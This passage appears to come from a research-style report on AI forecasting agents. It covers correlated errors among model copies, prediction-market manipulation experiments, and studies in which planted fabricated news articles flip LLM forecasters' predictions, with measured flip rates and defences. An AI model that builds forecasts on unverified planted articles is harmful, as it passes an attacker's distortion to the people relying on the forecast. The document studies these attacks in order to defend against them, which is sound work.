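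The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, but it had also moved towards the right answers. After adjusting for that, the crowd moved about 0.2 points towards the models for every 10 points that had separated them (95% interval −0.3 to 0.7), which could easily be chance. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It also covered a time when ChatGPT was about two months old, and it used later models' forecasts as a proxy for ChatGPT's influence. The result is therefore weak evidence about people who consult much better agents in 2026.

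Spiro also found that before ChatGPT, the models' biases by subject resembled the crowd's, with a correlation of 0.87, and inferred that the models learned their biases from people. This is plausible, but the correlation covers just five subjects, and the same luck again affects both people and models. On technology, the models' probabilities averaged 25 points too high, and so did the crowd's on 16 early questions. If fewer of those events happened than anyone could reasonably have expected, both would look biased.

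### Copies of one model

Questions of fact with settled answers avoid the problem of luck. When such questions have several wrong answers, researchers can also check whether two models choose the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares more than 300 models this way. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer, and more accurate models did so more often. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although neither company has announced a link between the models.

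Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces a measure that corrects for this and finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Better models may therefore share a larger proportion of their mistakes, even if they make fewer of them.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a market would help. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, traded with an LMSR market maker on questions with one right and one wrong answer. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to only 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

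Adding copies didn't help. The market's accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% with 5, 10, 20 or 40 copies, and the effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference training, in which a developer shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one. They compared the open model Tulu 3 just before and just after this step. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one about nine times larger. They attribute this to the training pushing a model towards one favoured answer, so repeated attempts differ less. The larger version's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so a developer would have good reason to keep the training.

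These results are better evidence of how copies of a model behave than of how well agents forecast. The models were small by current standards and answered factual questions from memory. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and models trained on the same internet text are especially likely to make the same mistakes on it. Agents that run their own searches might differ more from one another.

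Models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.68 for copies of the same model. Kota's three models, which came from different developers and shared one packet of search results while resolving Kalshi questions, had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69. None of these correlations was measured on forecasts of neglected questions.

### Why bigger teams of bots did worse

FutureEval tests larger groups of bots on real forecasts. In the spring, Metaculus compared bot teams of different sizes with the Pros. The best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew past ten, then levelled off at about 50 bots. In the summer, Wilson found that the top ten bots as a team scored −0.26 and all 274 together scored −12.08, so the full team typically gave about 11% less probability than the Pros to what happened.

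Shared error can't explain that drop by itself. If all the bots were equally good and made nearly the same mistakes, the score would level off as more were added. It fell because Metaculus built the teams by rank, so every larger team included weaker bots. More than 60 of the spring entrants were Metaculus's own test bots, which shared a prompt and ran on models of very different quality.

The lack of improvement from two bots to ten is more relevant to shared error, because adding bots with independent mistakes should have kept improving the combined forecast. But the tenth bot was probably somewhat weaker than the first, which would hide part of the gain, and 99 questions are too few to measure small differences. A better test would draw random teams of different sizes from a pool of about equally good bots. If teams of ten did no better than teams of three, shared error would be the likely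 reason.

### Different models, roles and sources

The obvious remedy is to combine models that make different mistakes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that duplicates what the group already has. Suppose an agent is typically off by 10 points. Averaging its forecasts with those of an equally good agent whose errors have a 0.9 correlation with its own reduces the typical error to 9.7 points. Averaging them instead with those of a worse agent, typically off by 15 points but with uncorrelated errors, reduces it to 9.0. But if the worse agent is typically off by more than about 17 points, the equal-weight average is less accurate than the first agent alone.

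Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tested this with newer models on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. They gathered research on each question in advance and put it in the models' prompts. They tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model. The best combination had two forecasts from an open model with extra training in forecasting, and one each from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.

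Grok 4 was the third most accurate model by itself, but it was the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar. The researchers chose the best team using the same 113 questions on which they scored it, and they give no margins of error, so a different team might do best on new questions.

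Their measure of similarity compares the forecasts with one another, not with outcomes, so luck can't inflate it. A sponsor could calculate it for neglected questions long before they resolve. It would show when a second model is nearly redundant, but not whether all the models are wrong.

Assigning roles requires only one model. Begin and colleagues gave their ten agents roles such as skeptic and domain expert, which lowered the error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 and raised the effective number of agents from 1.6 to about 2. Accuracy rose from 70% to 73%, but that could be chance. Setting the agents to different levels of randomness lowered the correlation about as much, but accuracy fell to 66%.

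*I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights* (Jozefiak, 2026) compared five agents that had different roles and sources of information with five identical ones. The varied team did better on 9 of 14 nights, a result that chance would produce about a fifth of the time if the teams were equally good. Its Brier score was 0.0225, against 0.0275 for the clones. But a constant forecast did as well as either team, and Jozefiak traced the result to a base rate that he had got wrong by a factor of 15. He reports that the agents did reason differently, but that this didn't make them skilful.

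Giving agents different evidence looks more promising. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) collected up to 20 documents for each of 250 Polymarket questions and had three copies of GPT-5.4 mini forecast them. Each copy read the most relevant half of the documents and a separate share of the rest. After a first forecast, the copies exchanged written arguments and the documents they had cited, but not their probabilities, and then forecast again. In a comparison group, every copy read all the documents, and the copies also exchanged probabilities. The researchers repeated the test on 231 questions from another benchmark, FutureX.

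| Method | Brier score, Polymarket | Brier score, FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Same documents, probabilities exchanged | 0.182 | 0.243 |
| Same documents, probabilities hidden | 0.165 | 0.243 |
| Divided documents, probabilities hidden | 0.165 | 0.221 |
| Constant forecast at the true yes rate | 0.178 | 0.229 |

In the comparison group, one round of discussion removed about three quarters of the disagreement between the copies, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. The group then did slightly worse than a constant forecast set at the true yes rate, though nobody would know that rate in advance.

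Hiding the probabilities accounted for the whole gain on the Polymarket questions, while dividing the documents accounted for the gain on FutureX. Both changes take almost no extra resources, so it makes sense to use them together. Copies with different documents still made many of the same errors, because they ran on the same model and shared three quarters of their starting documents. The survey similarly reports that discussion improves groups of different models but not groups of copies.

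In FutureEval, Metaculus found that prize-winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. This is consistent with the case for varied sources, but it doesn't prove that extra sources help, because the winning developers may simply have been more careful.

A neglected question may not have enough evidence to divide among agents. If a search on a state AI bill finds three articles, all rewritten from the sponsor's press release, giving one to each agent still leaves them all relying on the same source. The agents would need other evidence, such as committee records or the outcomes of similar bills.

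### When the agents are the only forecasters

On Spiro's questions, the models' probabilities averaged 7 to 14 points too high. The crowd scored much better, which was a reason to distrust the models. A neglected question has no crowd forecast for comparison, and its outcome may be years away. A user who gets 2%, 2% and 3% from three agents will naturally take the agreement as confirmation.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer is concealing a serious incident. She asks an agent to investigate, knowing that agents like it report no sign of a concealed incident 80% of the time when there is none and 20% of the time when there is one. One such report lowers the chance to 2.7%, and three independent reports would lower it to 0.17%. But if all three agents relied on the same company blog post, the second and third reports add nothing, and the chance is still 2.7%. Treating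 them as independent would make her underestimate the chance about sixteenfold.

In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded live daily advice from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on whether to buy or sell 24 large American stocks from February to November 2026. When all three gave advice on the same stock, they all recommended buying it 97% of the time in calm markets and 96% of the time after the market had fallen. Zhang calculates an error correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. The correlation was bound to be high, since models that all recommend buying must be right or wrong together. The unanimous advice was right only 7 to 9 percentage points more often than these stocks rose anyway, so the agreement should not have made an investor very confident.

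Nobody can measure the error correlation of the four models behind the Forecasting Research Institute's outlook on AI catastrophes, because the catastrophes haven't happened. If the correlation were 0.7, the four models together would provide only as much information as about 1.3 independent forecasters.

The correlation between AI forecasters' errors could also be different on questions that no market or crowd covers. Good Judgment suspects that AI forecasters lean on the market prices they are shown, which would make them all repeat the market's mistakes. Without a price to copy, they might disagree more, or they might disagree less because they would all find the same few articles. No study has compared the correlation on covered and uncovered questions.

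A sponsor with 1,000 neglected questions could pay skilled people to forecast a random 50 without seeing the agents' answers. If the people averaged 8% where the agents averaged 2%, she would know years before the outcomes that one group was probably wrong, and could read both sets of reasons to find out why. The people would have to do their own research. Top forecasters now use AI for research, and if they consulted the same models as the agents, agreement between the two groups would be much weaker evidence that the forecasts were right.

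## Experiments in manipulating forecasts and prices

Agents that run on the same model can all make the same mistake, either by accident or because an attacker causes it. Once a forecast influences a law or an insurance premium, somebody has a reason to distort it. Researchers have tested doing this by betting to move a market's price and by publishing false news for forecasting agents to find.

### Who would want to move a safety forecast

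A developer that opposes a safety bill would benefit from a low forecast of AI incidents, and campaigners for the bill would benefit from a high one. A government might want an AI agreement with a rival to look likely to fail, so that its own refusal to sign seems sensible. A trader may care only that the price rises after she buys.

People have also tried to manipulate forecasts and prices on other subjects. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, note that politicians have often bet on themselves to make their chances look better. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, cite a fake 2021 press release about a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Litecoin's price rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story.

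Staff at AI companies already bet on these markets. OpenAI fired an employee who, it said, had used its confidential information to trade, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Parisi's *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets* mentions similar allegations about employees of Google and KPMG. Such employees could also profit by spreading a false story or changing the outcome. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models traders who influence the event that settles their own contracts, and finds that they take money from ordinary traders. If a safety question depends on whether a developer publishes an admission, a few people at the company decide the answer.

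### Small bets on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi ran their main experiment on Manifold, a site where users write their own questions and bet a play currency. At the time, users could turn their winnings into donations to charity. The sample of 817 markets included 103 about AI, more than on any other subject. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers randomly bet yes, bet no or placed no bet in each market. Each bet moved the price by 5 percentage points, so the "yes" and "no" groups were 10 points apart even though the bets contained no information.

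| Time after the bets | Gap between the groups | Share of the gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The researchers chose only markets they could move by 5 points for $2 or less, at Manifold's donation rate. They later repeated the test on 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, moving each price by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. The gap in those markets shrank from 8 points to 4.6 in six days, so real money did not prevent the effect either.

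The shifts can last because traders learn from prices. A trader who is sure of her estimate will bet against a price that looks wrong, but one who is unsure may take the new price as a sign that someone has information she lacks. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, 11 traders who ignored the price when forming their opinions eventually reversed 40% of a shift, and 61 such traders reversed 82%. When the 11 traders gave the price 80% of the weight in their estimates, they reversed only 16%, and traders who adopted the price as their estimate reversed none of the shift.

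*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in a simulated election market. A rich trader with a biased opinion could move the price temporarily, and the distortion was larger and lasted longer when other traders followed the price or learned slowly. The size of the distortion depended on the trader's share of the money in the market. In 2024 a French trader temporarily raised Donald Trump's odds on Polymarket by betting $45 million on him. In a market with only a few hundred dollars, almost anyone could have a similar effect.

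This is a bad sign for markets that rely on forecasting agents, because many of the systems on ForecastBench do little more than repeat the price they are shown. Such agents would not correct a manipulated price. Bots already did a large part of the trading on Manifold, and many of them looked for mispriced contracts, but the price shifts still lasted. Those bots were trading in 2023 and 2024, however, and a good agent that did its own research might do better.

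Markets with more traders recovered faster. After a week, traders had reversed 33% of the shift in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in the others. They had reversed 47% where Metaculus had the same question and 23% elsewhere. Both differences fit the theory, but neither is statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.056 and 0.096). Metaculus may also choose clearer or better-known questions, whose prices could recover faster for that reason.

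The researchers left out markets with fewer than 10 traders, as well as questions that would resolve after 2025. Many safety questions would have been left out for both reasons. If the pattern continues below 10 traders, prices on those questions would be even easier to distort.

### Whether manipulators pay for their own correction

Hanson has long argued that manipulators make prediction markets more accurate. In his Overcoming Bias post *Rah Price Manipulators*, he answers the worry that coal and oil companies would distort a market on climate change. A manipulator trades for reasons unrelated to the truth, so anyone who knows the truth can expect to win money from her. These expected winnings attract informed traders and pay for their research. Each of the manipulator's purchases still raises the price at that moment, but if traders know that manipulators may be present, prices should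 be more accurate on average than without them.

Hanson and Oprea (2009) model manipulation formally in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*. In their model, other traders don't know exactly what price the manipulator wants, but they allow for the price she probably wants, so a predictable push has no effect. More uncertainty about her target can make the average price more accurate, because traders then gain more from being informed.

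Hanson's argument is about markets where traders expect manipulation, so the Manifold experiment doesn't refute it. The experiment measured what happens after one secret bet in markets where traders had little reason to expect manipulation. Hanson also says the argument is not an absolute guarantee, since the theory makes assumptions that may not hold.

Laboratory results depend on how much the manipulators care about money. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues offered some traders a bonus for misleading observers who had to guess an asset's value from its price. The traders tried to mislead them, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate. However, these manipulators still bore their own trading losses. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) removed that restraint in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*. Their manipulators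 knew the asset's true value, had plenty of money and earned more the more wrongly the observers invested. They misled the observers, although the unfilled offers to buy and sell remained informative.

Deck and colleagues deliberately favoured the manipulators and ran only one session of each version, so their result shows what is possible rather than what is typical. But a developer trying to stop a law resembles these manipulators more than those in the earlier experiment, because it could accept losing thousands of dollars on a market to achieve its aim.

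The other difficulty is that informed traders can win very little in a small market. Suppose an LMSR market with *b* at $10 correctly prices an AI incident at 10%. A developer that buys "no" shares until the price falls to 5% pays 10 × ln(0.10 / 0.05) = $6.93, and expects to lose 21 cents of it. A trader who knows that 10% is right can expect to gain the same 21 cents by moving the price back. Murphy's agent cost 63 cents a question, so the developer would have to push the price down four times before the trader's expected gains covered one forecast. If the sponsor raised *b* to $390, one correction would cover an $8 forecast, but the developer would still lose only about $8 on average each time it pushed the price down.

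### An agent's forecast as the outside estimate

If a matching question on Metaculus helps traders recognise a wrong price, an agent's forecast could do the same where Metaculus has no question. For about a dollar, a sponsor could publish an agent's forecast beside every neglected market. Traders would then have a source of information besides the price, and a sudden gap between the forecast and the price would give readers a reason to be careful.

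The agent would have to forecast without seeing the price, because otherwise it might copy the manipulated number and appear to confirm it. The sponsor would therefore have to block market sites from the agent's searches, as Alur and colleagues did.

Nobody has tested whether an agent's forecast protects a market from manipulation. Someone could repeat Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment and display an agent's forecast on half of the markets, chosen at random. Judging by the variation in their data, about 600 markets would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one they found for Metaculus. Random assignment would also show whether the outside estimate itself causes the difference.

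### When the other agents are hostile

Begin and colleagues, who found that markets of identical agents did no better than a single agent, also ran an experiment in which they told some agents to push the group toward wrong answers. Ten copies of the same small model answered the same kind of two-answer quiz questions as before, either by trading in an LMSR market or by debating.

| Hostile agents out of ten | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
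|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

An agent working alone was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Debate did better while most agents were honest, but once most were hostile, misleading arguments spread faster than the honest agents could correct them. The market lost less accuracy than debate, though it was never more accurate than a single honest agent. The paper reports 67.6% accuracy for the market both with no hostile agents and with one, so either one hostile agent did no measurable harm or the first row repeats the figure for no hostile agents.

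The market may have withstood manipulation because agents kept their winnings from one question to the next. Accurate agents therefore had more to bet on later questions, and hostile ones had less. A debater who misleads the group has just as much influence in the next debate. The market's protection would take effect slowly on safety questions, because a hostile trader on a two-year question keeps her influence until it resolves.

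In another test, hostile agents skipped trades when the market was already confident. When eight of the ten agents were hostile, accuracy rose from 55% to 77%. Begin and colleagues conclude that the rising cost of moving an LMSR price can deter attackers. That may be true of attackers who want to save money, but the manipulators in Deck and colleagues' experiment had no such reason to hold back.

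A sponsor who chooses a few agents and asks them directly can keep hostile agents out, but she still has to worry about what the honest ones read.

### One false article

Agents depend on the news they find, and anyone can publish an article. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 measured how a false news story affects agents' forecasts. Both ran on stored collections of articles, so neither put false news on the public web.

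In September, *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested three forecasters built on small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The forecasters answered 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench by searching 17.4 million news articles, using only those collected before the forecast date. For each question, a language model wrote false articles that supported one answer. A forecast counted as flipped if it crossed 50% to the side the false articles supported.

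One false article flipped 56% of these forecasts. Running the same forecaster twice without false articles flipped 12%, because the models' answers vary from run to run. Five false articles flipped 74%, and ten flipped 89%. Reading more about the subject explains part of the increase, since five balanced articles flipped 30% of forecasts towards yes. One forecaster raised the chance that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95% after reading five false reports.

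These forecasters were easy to mislead partly because they weren't very accurate. Before any attack, the best of them had a Brier score of 0.184, where lower is better. Since 15% of the questions resolved yes, forecasting 15% every time would have scored 0.127. A stronger model might have detected that the reports conflicted with information it already had.

In November, Zhang and Stadie showed that stronger models are also vulnerable. They tested five recent models from different companies on 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction-market questions about sport, politics and economic figures. As a simple forecaster, each model read five passages from news articles and answered once. When a false article was placed among the five, the models reversed many of the forecasts that had disagreed with it, 82% of those on share prices and 74% of those on prediction-market questions. The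 false article changed half or more of all decisions, while a genuine article in the same position changed about a fifth, so the false claim had an effect beyond that of adding another document.

In a harder test, Zhang and Stadie checked whether a system would find the article by itself. They rebuilt two leading systems from their published descriptions: xAI's entry on ForecastBench, which averages eight runs of Grok, and AIA Forecaster, which Stadie helped to create. The table shows the share of opposing forecasts that each system reversed when it was given the article directly and when the article was only added to the collection it searched.

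| Subject | Simple forecaster: placed | Simple forecaster: own search | AIA Forecaster: placed | AIA Forecaster: own search | Grok system: placed | Grok system: own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 80% | 33% | 54% | 33% | 93% | 41% |
| Sport | 51% | 16% | 31% | 22% | 33% | 26% |
| Politics | 88% | 31% | 63% | 63% | 77% | 74% |
| Economic figures | 83% | 30% | 62% | 46% | 69% | 57% |

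The simple forecaster found the article in 17% to 33% of runs, depending on the subject. The two larger systems found it in 83% to 98%, because they ran many different searches. Searching this thoroughly helps them forecast, but it also makes them more likely to find a false story. For share prices, much of the simple forecaster's 33% is noise, since about 20% of opposing forecasts reversed even when it had not found the article.

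The results for politics are the most worrying for safety questions, because many of those questions are about laws and governments. When the systems did their own searches, AIA Forecaster reversed 63% of its opposing forecasts on politics and the Grok system reversed 74%. Forecasts about sport were much less affected. The study doesn't test why, but a team's past results may be harder to explain away than a politician's past statements.

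The models had little ability to tell true news from false. When asked about one passage at a time, four of them labeled 98% of the false articles as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones. The simple forecaster's written reasoning gave the false event as the reason for the forecast 95% of the time, and expressed doubt that the event had happened only 6% of the time. AIA Forecaster's supervising model noted weak sourcing in 29% of attacked runs, but was rarely confident enough to replace the agents' average.

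A user who tracked the forecaster's average accuracy would not have noticed the attack. On share prices, the simple forecaster predicted the right direction 48% of the time before the attack and 52% after it. Accuracy rose from 46% to 86% when the false article happened to suggest the right direction, and fell from 50% to 15% when it suggested the wrong one. The false articles were right about half the time, so the two effects cancelled out.

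Scores would help even less with unlikely dangers, because a forecast that an attacker has lowered will usually score better than a correct one.

Both studies mostly count forecasts that change sides, which is a crude measure for safety questions because raising a risk estimate from 1% to 8% could change a policy but would not count as a reversal. The prediction-market questions that Zhang and Stadie selected from Polymarket and Kalshi also resolved within 45 days. On share prices, the effect weakened at longer horizons, with the simple forecaster reversing 72% of opposing forecasts at seven days and 54% at 30 days. One article might therefore have less effect on a two-year forecast, though the attacker would also have two years to publish more.

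### What the defences cost

Zhang and Stadie tested two defences on share-price questions. In the first, a model reads every passage and discards those it considers fabricated. The second splits the articles into eight parts, makes a separate forecast from each and takes the median, so one false article can affect only one of the eight forecasts.

| Defence | Reversals without it | Reversals with it | Decisions changed with no attack | Decisions changed by simply rerunning the system |
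|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding suspect passages | 74% | 23% | 27% | 18% |
| Dividing the collection | 82% | 14% | 21% | 9% |

Each defence stopped most of the effect of a single article. The filter also discarded 34% of genuine passages and 47% of genuine articles that contained fresh news, so a forecaster that uses it will be slow to react to a real incident. Dividing the collection made the system respond about a third less to a genuine new article.

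With both defences in place, one false article reversed 11% of opposing forecasts, about the same as the 9% that reversed when the researchers reran the undefended system without an attack. The combination needed 48 model calls per forecast instead of one, which is affordable because the simple forecaster cost about a third of a cent per question. The bigger drawback was that forecasts became more cautious, and the share too close to zero to act on rose from 62% to 76%. When the researchers adapted their attacks, each defence used alone became much less effective. The combination held up better but also weakened against larger attacks.

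Dividing the collection works only for an organisation that controls its own archive. For agents that search the open web, as most contest bots do, the filter is the only one of these two defences available.

Lu and Zhang tested three defences. Accepting articles only from the 2,000 most common publishers in their collection reduced flips to about the noise level, without making the forecaster less accurate. Forecasting from each article separately and taking the median reduced flips caused by a single false article to 18%, and improved the forecaster's ordinary Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. A statistical test for machine-written text removed all the false articles and 5% of the genuine ones. All three defences were much less effective against attacks designed to get around them.

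A list of approved publishers would work poorly for long-tail questions. Preseen's bot got useful information from an Ethiopian election board and Vatican newsletters, which a list of common news publishers could easily leave out. Such a list could just as easily omit a state committee's website or a safety researcher's blog.

### Why neglected questions are probably more exposed

A false article should mislead an agent more when the agent finds few genuine ones. If an agent finds 20 genuine articles about a famous lawsuit, a false one makes up about 5% of what it reads. If it finds three about an obscure state bill, a false one makes up 25%, and the genuine ones may not contradict it. This is an inference, because neither study kept the question the same and varied the amount of genuine news.

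Some of their results support the idea that false articles have less influence when there is more genuine material alongside them. When false articles made up at least three quarters of what Lu and Zhang's forecaster kept after filtering, its probabilities moved by an average of 39 points, compared with about 22 points across all the questions in that test. In Zhang and Stadie's study, the false article was one of five passages for the simple forecaster and changed 60% of its decisions. For AIA Forecaster's individual agents, it was one of about 22 passages and changed 39% of their decisions. On questions about whether a price would reach some level, genuine price reports crowded out the false article, and searches found it only 5% of the time.

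Other results suggest that the effect might be smaller than expected. A second version of Lu and Zhang's forecaster kept fewer articles, which raised the share of false articles from 41% to 74%, but the flip rate rose only from 74% to 77%. When AIA Forecaster used Grok 4.20 instead of the other models, it reversed 96% of opposing share-price forecasts, even though it read many other passages. Reading more does little to protect a model that treats a false report as completely reliable. Researchers could test the inference directly by removing most of the genuine articles on well-covered questions from the collection and repeating the attack.

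Thin coverage would also make the defences' drawbacks worse. If a filter has a 39% chance of discarding each genuine passage, as the combined defence did, and an agent has found only three, there is a 77% chance (1 − 0.61³) that the agent loses at least one. Taking the median of separate forecasts helps only if most of them come from genuine articles. Zhang and Stadie suggest giving less weight to events that only one source reports. This is sensible for a claim about Disney, but on a neglected question most true events will also have only one source.

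A large company also tends to deny a false story about itself quickly, as Walmart did, but nobody may bother to deny a false report about a committee vote on an AI bill. An agent could check that report against the legislature's records, and many safety questions concern events that leave similar records. Neither study let its forecasters check records, so they may have been easier to fool than an agent that can look up a court filing or a bill's history. Official records would help less with a question about a developer's secret test results, because the company is the only source and may itself want to move the forecast.
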